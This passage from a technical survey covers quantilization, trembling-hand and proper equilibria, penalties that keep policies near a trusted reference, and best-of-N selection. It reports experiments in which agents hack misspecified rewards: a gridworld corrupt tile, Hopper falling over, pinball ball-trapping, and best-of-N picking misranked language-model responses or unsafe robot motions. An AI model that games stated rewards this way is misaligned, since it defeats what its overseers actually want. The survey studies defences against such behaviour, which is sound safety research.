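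The difference grows with the number of agents. Suppose ten agents each raise the probability of a rare action from 0.01 to 0.05, and the danger is that all ten take it at once. That event becomes 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, times as likely, but the agents' divergences add up to only 0.41, so the KL penalty barely increases.

### When other agents don't behave as expected

A mutually quantilal agent's guarantee holds only while the other agents follow the policies used in the calculation. If one of them changes its policy, the group may enter states that the trusted group rarely or never visits, even if every other agent imitates perfectly.

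Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, study this problem for agents that copy experts from records. Whether the copies are in equilibrium, as the experts are, depends on a number much like Kosoy's maximum ratio. This number is the largest factor by which a state becomes more common when one player switches to a best reply against some possible opponent while the other player remains an expert. If the switch leads to a state that the experts never visit, the factor is infinite and the records contain no examples of how to respond there. Earlier work proved that no method can avoid this dependence if it learns only from such records.

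One remedy is to let the learner query the experts for the action they would take in any state it reaches. Another is to describe states by features, so that the learner can generalize from familiar states to similar new ones. With suitable features, a finite number replaces the infinite ratio. This helps with imitation but doesn't give a quantilal guarantee, because two states may call for the same action and still carry very different hidden penalties.

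Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, build caution about other agents into the equilibrium. Each agent plans against an imagined adversary that distorts the opponents' behaviour and the environment's transitions but is penalised more for larger distortions. Suppose a partner behaves as expected 99% of the time, for a payoff of 1, and otherwise makes a mistake that gives −10. The average payoff is 0.89, but under one standard form of risk aversion, at strength 1, the agent values the arrangement at −5.40, because the adversary makes the mistake look far more likely than it is.

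The agents also choose better actions more often instead of always choosing the best one. Combined with risk aversion, this gives a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium. Nash equilibria can change abruptly when payoffs change slightly. If matching on L yields 1.00 and matching on R yields 0.99, the best equilibrium is for both agents to play L, but if matching on R yields 1.01, the best equilibrium is for both to play R. Gonzales and colleagues prove that their equilibrium policies change only in proportion to changes in the estimated payoffs, which matters for agents that must learn payoffs from data. In tests on coordination tasks, their agents did about as well as others when playing with copies of themselves, and better with unfamiliar partners.

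Their adversary starts from what the opponents actually do, whereas Kosoy's starts from what trusted agents would do. They also have no trusted reference for an agent's own actions. The usual way to make choices more random is to add an entropy term, which is equivalent to a KL penalty towards choosing uniformly at random. An action that no human operator would take therefore starts with the same weight as any other. Replacing the uniform distribution with trusted behaviour would correct this, but the probability of a rare action could still grow exponentially with its stated value.

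## Minimum action probabilities in games between several players

Game theorists used minimum action probabilities long before anyone applied them to quantilization. The economist Reinhard Selten introduced them in 1975 to model mistakes, such as a trembling hand pressing the wrong button. In his perturbed games, every player must take each available action with at least some small positive probability. The minimums can differ between actions, but those at any one decision must add up to less than 1. A trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is a limit of Nash equilibria of perturbed games as all the minimums shrink to zero. Every finite game has at least one, and each is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

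In games with several moves, a Nash equilibrium strategy only has to do well at the decisions that play actually reaches. Selten's definition addresses this weakness. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) gives a zero-sum example in which player 1 should end the game with the first move. If player 1 continues by mistake, player 2 can gain an extra 5. In one Nash equilibrium, player 2's strategy gives up this gain, which doesn't lower player 2's payoff as long as player 1 never makes the mistake. In the perturbed game, player 1 sometimes continues, so player 2 does better by taking the 5.

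### Removing an equilibrium with floors

The effect is easiest to see when two agents with a common reward each choose A or B once:

| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B |
|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | 1 | 0 |
| First agent plays B | 0 | 0 |

Both agents playing A and both playing B are Nash equilibria, because neither agent can gain by switching alone. B is weakly dominated, meaning it never earns more than A and sometimes earns less.

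If every action must have probability at least f > 0, the second agent plays A with at least that probability, so the first agent's expected reward is at least f from playing A and 0 from playing B. The first agent therefore plays B with only the minimum probability f, and by the same argument so does the second. The only equilibrium of the perturbed game has both agents playing A with probability 1 − f, for an expected reward of (1 − f)². As f shrinks to zero, this approaches the equilibrium in which both play A, so "both play B" is not trembling-hand perfect.

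The result can depend on which mistakes are possible. Suppose each agent also has an action C. The common reward is −9 if one agent plays C and the other plays A, −7 if one plays C and the other plays B, and −10 if both play C. C is worse than B whatever the other agent does. But if the other agent plays B and makes each possible mistake with probability f, playing A earns f − 9f = −8f on average and playing B earns −7f. B is then the best choice, so "both play B" becomes trembling-hand perfect.

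Roger Myerson noticed this problem in 1978 and proposed proper equilibrium to fix it. Players still make mistakes, but they play a worse action with at most a small fraction ε of the probability of a better one. In the example, when one agent plays B, the other loses about 7 by playing C and almost nothing by playing A, so it must play C much less often than A. If it plays A with probability p and C with probability at most εp, the first agent gains at least p(1 − 2ε) by playing A instead of B. "Both play B" is therefore not a proper equilibrium.

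### Exact methods

For games with two players, Farina and Gatti (2017), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, turn the floors into linear constraints. Their unknowns are the probabilities r(q) with which a player's own choices produce each sequence q of that player's moves. If the player may take action a after q, a floor of f on a becomes

r(qa) ≥ f × r(q).

Kosoy's program imposes a floor in the same way, through a constraint on φ(s,a), but it uses states instead of sequences of moves.

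With fixed floors, each player's best reply solves a linear program. In a zero-sum game the two players' programs combine into one, so an equilibrium takes polynomial time to compute. With other payoffs the result is a linear complementarity problem. A player may take an action more often than its floor requires only if the action is a best reply, so each action's probability above the floor multiplied by its shortfall in payoff must be zero. In a zero-sum game these products cancel, but with other payoffs they remain. Farina and Gatti solve the problem with Lemke's algorithm, which moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Each move takes polynomial time, but the number of moves can be exponential, and the problem is PPAD-complete, like finding an ordinary Nash equilibrium.

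Finding a perfect equilibrium also requires knowing how small the floors must be. Suppose a player can take a safe payoff of 0.99 or a risky one, which is 1 if the opponent plays correctly and −9 if the opponent slips. If the opponent slips with the minimum probability f, the risky action earns 1 − 10f on average. This is better than the safe payoff only if f is below 0.001, so a calculation with f = 0.01 would wrongly choose the safe action. Farina and Gatti derive a floor small enough that the corner that solves the problem at that floor also solves it at every smaller one. Setting f to zero in the formula for that corner then gives an exact perfect equilibrium.

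The small floor has only polynomially many digits, so the whole procedure takes polynomial time for zero-sum games. But Farina, Kroer and Sandholm (2017), in *Regret Minimization in Behaviorally-Constrained Zero-Sum Games*, consider such methods of theoretical interest only. A game with n sequences needs numbers with about n log n bits of precision, which for 1,000 sequences is roughly 10,000 bits, or 3,000 decimal digits.

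Fixed floors avoid this difficulty. Farina and Gatti interpret them as imperfect control, for example in robots whose movements sometimes go wrong. An equilibrium of the game with fixed floors then gives each player a strategy for acting when it can't rule out its own errors.

### Approximate methods for larger games

Linear programming becomes impractical for game trees with more than roughly 100 million nodes, according to Kroer and colleagues. Larger zero-sum games need methods that improve both players' strategies step by step, and researchers have adapted two of these methods to handle minimum action probabilities.

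In regret minimisation, a program plays both sides of the game many times. A player's regret for an action is the extra amount it would have earned by always taking that action. At each round, the player takes the actions with positive regret in proportion to their regrets. As both players' average regrets approach zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. With floors, Farina and colleagues use the rule

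probability of a = floor on a + (1 − sum of all floors at this decision) × (positive regret of a) / (sum of positive regrets).

For example, with three actions, a floor of 0.01 on each probability, and positive regrets of 3, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.7375, 0.2525 and 0.01. The rule resembles Kosoy's lottery, in which the controller chooses freely only on a blank draw. The regrets must be measured against strategies that respect the floors, since the player could not have followed any others. With that change, the guarantee is the same as without floors, and the bound on average regret over T rounds falls in proportion to 1/√T.

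Farina and colleagues tested the method on Leduc hold'em, a small poker game in which each player receives one private card and the players share a public card. They used decks of six and ten cards and gave every action the same minimum probability, with values from 0.001 to 0.1. They measured the players' total regret in the original game, which shows how far the players' strategies are from a Nash equilibrium, and the largest regret at any single decision, assuming that play had reached it.

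| Floor on every action | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Total regret keeps falling, but some rarely reached decisions remain very poor |
| 0.001 | Rarely reached decisions improve slowly |
| 0.005 or 0.01 | Regret becomes low at every decision reasonably quickly |
| 0.05 or 0.1 | Regret stays relatively high, because players must take bad actions too often |

In the ten-card game, the largest regret at a single decision was about a hundred times as high without floors as with well-chosen ones. The floors hardly slowed the fall in total regret, but they stopped it early, because further improvement eventually required taking bad actions less often than the floors allowed. At a decision with three actions, a floor of 0.1 gives at least 20% of the probability to actions other than the best one, while a floor of 0.005 gives them at least 1%. A designer therefore has to choose between a policy that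 is harder to exploit in ordinary play and one that responds better to unusual moves.

Kroer and colleagues adapted a different method, which smooths the players' best replies. An exact best reply can jump from one action to another when the opponent's strategy changes slightly, so the method adds an entropy term that makes the reply change gradually. It reduces the term's weight as the calculation proceeds. To handle a floor of f on each of n actions, the method converts every probability x into (x − f)/(1 − nf). The converted probabilities have no floors, so the existing smoothing functions still work. The error bound falls in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

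The ten-card game showed the same pattern, with floors between 0.005 and 0.01 again working best. Both papers suggest shrinking the floors during the calculation to combine fast early progress with an accurate final result, but neither gives a method. If the floors shrink too quickly, the result may no longer be close to a perfect equilibrium, and if they shrink too slowly, they still limit its accuracy.

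### More players and common goals

With three or more players, exact equilibria may require irrational probabilities, so the practical task is to approximate one. *The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (Etessami, Hansen and colleagues, 2014) proves that getting close to a perfect equilibrium is as hard as getting close to a Nash equilibrium, up to polynomial factors. One can check a proposed Nash equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with the payoffs from its other strategies, but checking that an equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect is NP-hard with three players.

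Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues (2026) show in *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* that checking remains NP-hard even if the three players share the same reward. They study potential games, where a single function rises or falls by the same amount as the payoff of any player who changes action. A team with a common reward is the simplest case, since the reward itself is the function. Potential games always have a perfect equilibrium in which no player intends to randomise. Finding one is complete for PLS, a class of problems that involve finding a local optimum by repeated small improvements. Finding a Nash equilibrium in which no player randomises is also PLS-complete.

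To find one, Anagnostides and colleagues let players take turns switching to better actions, and treat the floor as a symbol f instead of a number. Expected payoffs are then polynomials in f. For very small f, the program can compare two payoffs by their constant terms and, if these are equal, by their coefficients of f, then f², and so on. In the game with actions A and B, an agent whose partner intends B expects a payoff of f from A and 0 from B, so it switches to A.

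Treating the minimum action probability as a symbol can make the search exponentially faster or slower, depending on the game. In one example, two players can each choose an escape action, and everyone receives a large reward if both do. Neither gains by escaping alone, so ordinary improvement steps may never reach that outcome and can continue for exponentially many steps elsewhere. When the calculation allows for mistakes by the players, each sees a small chance that the other will escape, and both quickly choose to do so. In another game, the path to a Nash equilibrium is short, but the path to a perfect equilibrium is exponentially long.

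The symbolic approach fails with gradient methods, which change probabilities gradually. Suppose both agents in the game with A and B start by playing A with probability f. In the paper's example, each gradient step multiplies this probability by 1.5. After T steps it is 1.5ᵀ × f, which goes to zero as f does for any fixed T. In this limit both agents play B, the equilibrium that floors were supposed to remove.

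A small minimum probability is enough. Agents that start with a 0.001 probability of playing A reach the highest allowed probability after 18 steps, and agents that start at one in a million reach it after 35. In another game with two players and two actions each, Anagnostides and colleagues ran ordinary gradient steps from four starting points, and the players often ended at equilibria with much lower total payoffs than the best one. With minimum probabilities of 0.01, the players converged to the best equilibrium.

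Floors with polynomially many digits are small enough for an exact answer in polymatrix potential games, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each involve one other player. In general potential games, the floor may need to be far smaller. Anagnostides and colleagues construct a game with 4n + 1 players and two actions each. For every floor between 1/2 and 2^(−2ⁿ), the perturbed game has an equilibrium in which some player's probability differs by at least 1/2 from its value in any given Nash equilibrium of the original game. With 41 players, even a floor of 2^(−1024), or about 10^(−308), is too large. The construction uses groups of players whose equilibrium probabilities are each the square of the one before (1/4, 1/16, 1/256 and so on), until they reach the floor.

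A mediator can make the problem easier. In *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games*, Marchesi and Gatti (2021) study players who receive private recommendations from a mediator and sometimes fail to follow them by mistake. They prove that an equilibrium that accounts for these mistakes can be computed in polynomial time for any number of players. The mediator provides shared randomness, which separately controlled quantilal agents lack. But the result only covers finding some equilibrium, and finding the one with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even without mistakes.

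### Proper equilibria in zero-sum games

*Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) adds a strict form of proper equilibrium to the list of solutions that can be computed in polynomial time. The paper ranks the actions at each decision separately, holding all other behaviour fixed, including the same player's later choices. ChatGPT played a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

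A fixed minimum probability for each action isn't enough, because worse mistakes have to be rarer. Ganzfried assigns the m actions at a decision probabilities proportional to 1, ε, ε² and so on, in any order, and allows mixtures of these orders. A player who maximises its payoff then gives the largest probability to the best action, the next largest to the second best, and so on. Listing every order is impractical for large m, since ten actions have 3,628,800 of them. Linear constraints with m² extra unknowns describe the same set of probabilities, or 100 extra unknowns for ten actions.

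The last step is to take the limit as ε goes to zero. Suppose a player can stop for a payoff of 1 or continue and then choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. The player could choose 0 by mistake after continuing, so continuing is worth slightly less than 1 and the player should stop. In the limit it never continues, so the probabilities of complete sequences no longer determine what it would do after continuing. Ganzfried's algorithm keeps these probabilities as formulas in ε and takes the limit of their ratios. In this example, the limit shows that the player would choose the payoff of 1 after continuing.

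Other definitions give different results for the example. In a quasi-perfect equilibrium, players allow for their opponents' future mistakes but not their own, so stopping and continuing are equally good. *Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2026) uses perturbed games to compute another version of proper equilibrium, which ranks complete plans instead of single actions. In one such equilibrium of Ganzfried's example, the player continues. Kosoy's floors are closer to Ganzfried's definition in this respect, because the controller has to plan around actions the floors will later force it to take.

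Ganzfried's result doesn't cover games with other payoffs, and the paper leaves an efficient implementation to future work.

### Tests and mistakes

Selten gives every action of every player a positive minimum probability and lets these minimums shrink to zero, to find out which equilibria survive small mistakes. Kosoy's search instead raises the minimum probabilities of one controller's actions, to find out how often a quantilal policy can take each action. The search relies on QVβ never exceeding QV.

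The inequality can fail when the opponent has floors too. In a zero-sum game, a player's own floors can only lower the payoff it can guarantee, while the opponent's floors can only raise it. In the earlier example of the goalkeeper and the striker, without floors or penalties for departing from a reference, the goalkeeper saves half of all shots in equilibrium. If the striker has to shoot left at least 70% of the time, the goalkeeper can guarantee saving 70% by always diving left. If the goalkeeper must also dive right at least 20% of the time, it can guarantee 62%, which is still more than half.

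With a common reward, floors can also raise the payoff by removing a bad equilibrium. In the game with actions A and B, the best equilibrium has payoff 1 and the worst has payoff 0, but with floors of 0.01 every equilibrium has payoff 0.98. Whether the floors raise or lower the payoff therefore depends on which equilibrium the players would have reached without them.

Kosoy's own game shows what would go wrong if the adversary had floors. In the worked example, the adversary spends two thirds of its budget on B and one third on C. Suppose it had to spend at least 10% on each of the four states. It would then spend 10% on the start state, 10% on A, 50% on B and 30% on C. B and C would be worth 4 each instead of 10/3, and the penalty on the start state would cost the controller 0.05, for a value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.05 = 1.95. Adding a floor of 0.1 on the controller's action a gives these results:

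| Floor on the controller | Floors on the adversary | Value |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.67 |
| 0.1 on a | None | 1.60 |
| None | 10% of the budget on each state | 1.95 |
| 0.1 on a | 10% of the budget on each state | 1.84 |

When both sides have floors, the value is higher than QV even though the controller has fewer options. The controller cannot rely on the extra value. The quantilal policy still guarantees only 1.67, because a real hidden penalty may fall entirely on B and C.

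The equality test would also fail. With the adversary's floors in place, a floor of about 0.264 on action a gives a value of exactly 5/3, the original QV. The search would accept this floor even though the quantilal policy never takes action a.

### Using small floors for quantilal policies

Selten's idea can still help a single quantilal controller because Kosoy's program, like a Nash equilibrium, allows any behaviour in states that the policy never reaches. Suppose A in the worked example led to a choice between a room with reward 2 and a room with reward 0, and the reference policy entered each half the time. The quantilal policy never takes action a, so the program might return either choice. If a fault took the agent to A, it might then enter the room with reward 0.

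Setting each action's minimum probability to a small fraction θ of its reference probability would correct this. The agent then reaches A occasionally, but too rarely to affect the maximum ratio, so its choice there depends only on the reward and it picks the better room whenever the minimums allow. Letting θ shrink to zero gives a quantilal policy that also behaves sensibly after such a fault.

This remedy doesn't work for agents that randomise separately. In the matching example, setting each agent's floors to a fraction of its own reference probabilities makes mismatches possible. The reference pair never mismatches, so the agents have no guarantee, however small the fraction. To get one, they would have to use a shared signal to decide when to follow the reference, and then follow it together.

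*Stability and Perfection in Constrained Weighted Network Games* (2026) proves that some network games with constraints have no trembling-hand equilibrium if play with mistakes must satisfy the same constraints as intended play. It then changes the definition so that an equilibrium exists under standard assumptions.

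## Experiments with policies anchored to a reference

It is unclear whether anyone has run Kosoy's algorithm on a practical problem, but researchers have tested related methods that keep a policy close to a reference. The results are relevant to Kosoy's choices to limit visits instead of actions and to limit the largest ratio instead of an average.

### Early quantilizers

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* describes an early test that used no human behaviour. An agent moves around a grid of 25 tiles. One tile displays a reward of 1, but its true reward is 0. One, two or four goal tiles have a true reward of 0.9, and the rest have 0.1. The quantilizing agent wanders until it has visited every tile. It then picks a tile at random from those whose displayed reward is at least a threshold δ, and stays there.

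The paper compares this agent with Q-learning, a standard method that learns to maximise the displayed reward, and with a softmax version that favours high-value actions without always taking the best one. After a million steps, the average true rewards over 100 runs were:

| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax | Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
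| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

Q-learning spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizer's results varied widely between runs because each run settled on one tile and earned either about 0.9 or almost nothing. With two and four goal tiles, the averages were close to the 0.60 and 0.72 expected from a fair draw. With one goal tile, the agents with higher thresholds did far worse than the expected 0.45, and the paper doesn't explain why.

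Taylor's bound fits most of these results if the reference is a uniform draw from all 25 tiles. The corrupt tile has a hidden cost of 1, so the reference's average cost is 0.04. Drawing from five tiles instead makes each five times as likely and raises the average cost to 0.2, and drawing from two raises it to 0.5. With δ = 0.2, the measured gaps between displayed and true reward were 0.18 and 0.46.

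However, a uniform draw is a poor substitute for trusted behaviour because it protects the agent only if good states far outnumber corrupt ones. The paper's theorem assumes this, and also that the agent can reach any state and stay there. Under these assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent loses at most 0.06 of reward per step on average.

The same paper shows why choosing actions at random gives less protection than choosing states at random. Suppose one action leads to a good state and 99 others lead to a corrupt state that looks slightly better. An agent that chooses randomly among the actions almost always ends up in the corrupt state, whereas one that chooses randomly between the two states ends up there half the time.

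Carey tested quantilizers built from human play. The method ranks recorded games by the stated reward, keeps the top fraction q and trains a neural network to imitate the players in those games. Carey used three tasks in which the stated reward differs from the true one:

| Task | Stated reward | True reward | Recorded games | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | How far right the car is | −1 for each step before the car reaches the goal | 901 | Somewhat worse |
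| Hopper | How far the one-legged robot leans forward | Time upright plus distance travelled | 3,835 | Much better at q = 0.01, little different at larger q |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 | Somewhat worse |

Reinforcement learning on the stated reward failed in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill, the Hopper robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilizers earned more true reward than these agents in every task, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad.

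The theory predicts a different pattern. Video Pinball is the only task in which the hidden term is always a penalty, so it is the only one to which the quantilizer's guarantee applies. One likely reason for the mismatch is that the top 1% of the recordings contains 38 games of Hopper but only four of Video Pinball, which is very little data for training a network. Leaning forward was also associated with better performance in the human games of Hopper, so the selected games really were better.

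If the network copied the selected games perfectly, it would visit no state more than 1/q times as often as the original players did, which is the kind of limit a quantilal policy satisfies. An imperfect copy can drift into states that no player visited. In Hopper, the network also averages its predictions for each joint. If half of the players push a joint forward and half push it back, the robot does neither, which may be something no player did. Carey's quantilizers therefore approximate the limit but do not guarantee it.

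### Limiting visits and limiting actions

Laidlaw and colleagues directly compared limits on visits with limits on actions. Besides the simulations of traffic, pandemic policy and blood glucose, they trained a chatbot and a robot that waters tomatoes on a small grid. A small reward model supplied the chatbot's stated reward, and a much larger one supplied its true reward. The robot got a high stated reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered.

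The reference for traffic is a network that imitates a standard model of human driving. For the pandemic, the network imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and ones governments actually used, and for glucose it imitates a standard insulin controller. The tomato robot's reference was trained on the true reward but takes a random action 10% of the time, which leaves room for improvement. For the chatbot, the reference is the language model before any training on rewards.

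The researchers subtracted a penalty for departing from the reference. They used the KL or chi-squared divergence to measure departures in action probabilities, state visits or state-action visits. They tried a range of penalty weights for every combination, with five random seeds per weight. The table gives the median true reward at the best weight. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

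| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Stated reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | same as actions | 7.07 |
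| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | same as actions | 9.07 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

In the pandemic and glucose simulations, limits on actions brought no real improvement over the reference. For glucose, none of the 21 penalty weights tested on actions gave a median above the reference's. For the pandemic, the best KL result was 0.06 higher than the reference's, no more than the usual difference between seeds. Limits on visits improved on the reference in both simulations. The best one achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward for glucose, but only 21% for the pandemic.

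The traffic results are less clear-cut. The chi-squared limit on states did much worse than either limit on actions. The KL limit on states had a good median, but its results varied enormously between seeds, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. Both limits on state-action pairs were more reliable and beat the limits on actions.

The proof that limits on actions can fail shows why small changes matter. In part of the construction, an agent waits in a good state, and the reference policy leaves for a permanent bad state with probability 1 − λ at each step. The stated reward wrongly favours the bad state. Suppose a new policy doubles the chance of leaving. With λ = 0.99, the chance rises from 1% to 2%, and with λ = 0.9999, it rises only from 0.01% to 0.02%. The share of time in the bad state grows by a third in both cases, but the KL divergence between the action probabilities is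 about a hundred times smaller in the second. A penalty on actions strong enough for an impatient agent can therefore be far too weak for a patient one. A cap on visits, such as Kosoy's, is equally strict in both cases.

The results support limiting visits more strongly than choosing chi-squared over KL. Chi-squared did better than KL in all four tasks when applied to state-action pairs, but in only two when applied to states. The chatbot experiment, in which a language model compared the trained chatbots' answers with those of the reference, gives some further evidence for chi-squared. With the chi-squared penalty, the trained chatbot won between 52% and 54% of comparisons for every seed. With the KL penalty, the median was 51.5%, but one seed's chatbot won only 12%.

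If a policy visits a state 100 times as often as the reference does, that state counts as 100 in the chi-squared average but only as 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, in the KL average. The experiments did not include Kosoy's maximum ratio, which is even stricter.

The maximum ratio would also be hard to estimate with their method, which trains a classifier to tell whether a visit came from the new policy or the reference. When the classifier is accurate, its log-odds equal the logarithm of the ratio between the two visit shares. For the chi-squared penalty, the training program subtracts a multiple of this ratio from the stated reward, updates the policy and then retrains the classifier. Extreme ratios made this unstable, and training crashed unless the researchers capped the penalty. They also discarded the top and bottom 1% of ratios when estimating the divergence. A designer who wants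 Kosoy's guarantee can't discard the largest ratios, since they determine the worst case.

A designer would also have trouble choosing the penalty weight. The researchers picked the best weight by looking at the true reward, which a designer usually lacks. In the glucose simulation, the chi-squared limit on state-action pairs beat the reference at weights of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.025 but did much worse at 0.0025 and 0.05. The result at 0.05 is surprising, since a strong penalty should return the policy to the reference. The approximate training is a likely cause. Kosoy's linear program avoids this problem because it returns exactly the reference policy when η is high enough.

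### Choosing the best of N samples

Best-of-N sampling is a common way to get better answers from a language model without retraining it. It draws N responses from the model, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. This approximates a quantilizer for a single decision, with the language model as the reference. A response can be returned only if it is among the N samples, and the probability of that is at most N times its reference probability. Best-of-N sampling therefore raises the probability of any response by at most a factor of N, the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 1/N.

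*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the whole distribution of best-of-N responses. Let u be the rank of a response by stated reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of a response of rank u by N × u^(N−1). For N = 10, this factor is 10 at the very top but only 3.9 at rank 0.9. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a factor of 10 throughout the top tenth and never picks a response below it. Best-of-10 takes 35% of its responses from the lower nine tenths, so it earns less stated reward than the quantilizer with the same worst-case bound on hidden cost.

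Best-of-N comes closer to a true quantilizer if the program returns one of the best k responses at random, which lowers the cap from N to N/k. Choosing among the best 100 of 1,000 has the same cap as best-of-10 and almost always returns a response from near the top tenth. With k/N fixed, drawing more samples makes the approximation more accurate without raising the cap, whereas each extra sample in ordinary best-of-N raises it.

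Several studies have found that best-of-N sampling gives worse answers when N is too large. *AlpacaFarm*, a 2023 test of methods that learn from human feedback, trained reward models on preference data with 25% of the labels wrong, about how often human judges disagree. According to *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025), the quality of AlpacaFarm's best-of-N responses declined once N exceeded 16.

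Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, the true reward from best-of-N sampling only rises, only falls, or changes direction exactly once as N grows. In one experiment, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and altered the stated reward so that it ranked the top few percent in reverse order of true quality. If this affects the top 5%, best-of-10 picks a misranked response 40% of the time, and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 would do so half the time, however many samples it used.

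A soft version of best-of-N reduces the damage by choosing one of the N responses at random, with higher-scoring responses more likely to be chosen. With the best setting, it earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-N from roughly N = 50 onwards, even when only the top 5% was misranked. Finding that setting requires some examples of the true reward. In a second experiment, which used reward models trained on noisy preferences, some reward models were so poor that any selection made the responses worse, so the best choice in those cases was the reference itself.

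### What pessimism adds

A pessimistic method assumes that a high score may be wrong when the evidence for it is weak. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show how much depends on the reference. They measure how well it covers a better policy by a number C, the average ratio of the better policy's probabilities to the reference's, taken under the better policy. This is the chi-squared divergence plus 1. For C of at least 16, no selection method can guarantee to come closer to the better policy than

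¼ × √(C × mean squared error of the reward model).

For example, if C is 100 and the typical error is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the method falls short by at least 0.25 in some case.

Best-of-N can match the best possible guarantee if N is well chosen and the maximum ratio between the better policy and the reference is small. If only the average ratio is small, it can fall short even with the best N. Huang and colleagues replace best-of-N with a method that imitates a chi-squared penalty through rejection sampling, which accepts or discards each sample at random. With this method, extra samples above a certain N no longer raise the stated reward, so performance doesn't decline. On school mathematics problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as N grew, while the new method's levelled off.

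Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, consider that approach too conservative because it penalises all unusual responses, including good ones. They penalise individual responses that look unfamiliar to the reward model. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. When its prediction is far off for a new response, the program lowers that response's score. The researchers trained the small network only on school mathematics problems and then tested it on two harder sets as well. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

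| Selection by | School maths, best N | School maths, N = 512 | Competition maths, best N | Competition maths, N = 512 | Mixed reasoning, best N | Mixed reasoning, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On the two harder sets, the reward model's scores were so unreliable that it worked best to ignore them and select the most familiar response, which is closer to imitation. The features also mattered. On school mathematics, a version that predicted the features of a random network scored at most 74.9% at N = 512.

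The penalty for unfamiliar responses has no worst-case guarantee like Kosoy's. A harmful response that resembles typical ones receives little penalty, and unfamiliarity does not measure how much more likely selection makes a response. The only general bound is still the factor of N, which is 512 here.

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a robot policy propose N short movements, score each in a simulator with deliberate errors and carry out the best. The robot repeats this every five steps for up to 200 steps, so it makes up to 40 selections. With N = 75, the worst-case factor for the whole sequence is 75⁴⁰, or about 10⁷⁵, which is too large to give any protection.

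The average results were much better than this worst case. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the rate of safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a simulator without errors. But the rate of safety violations fell only from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% without errors. Results got worse for some groups of tasks. Khattar and colleagues singled out one group, involving simulated human hands, because it showed this effect strongly. In that group, raising N from 30 to 75 lowered safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%.

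Rejecting every movement that the simulator predicts to be unsafe did not solve the problem. At the same recorded decisions, the number of unsafe movements that passed this check and were selected rose from 95 with N = 5 to 161 with N = 75, because a larger search finds more movements that the simulator wrongly rates as both safe and effective. Soft selection helped modestly. With one kind of simulator error, it raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The best degree of softness differed between kinds of error, so a designer would have to know something about the errors in advance to choose it.

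### Anchoring several players to human play

The best-known experiments with several players use games in which people already share conventions. In Diplomacy, seven players move armies and fleets at the same time and need one another's support to win. An agent that learns only by playing against copies of itself may settle on an equilibrium that human players don't recognise. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2022) addresses this problem in the version of the game without messages. The method first trains a network to imitate human players, then searches for an equilibrium with a KL penalty on each player for departing from the imitated behaviour. The weight of the penalty varies at random, to represent players who follow human habits more or less closely.

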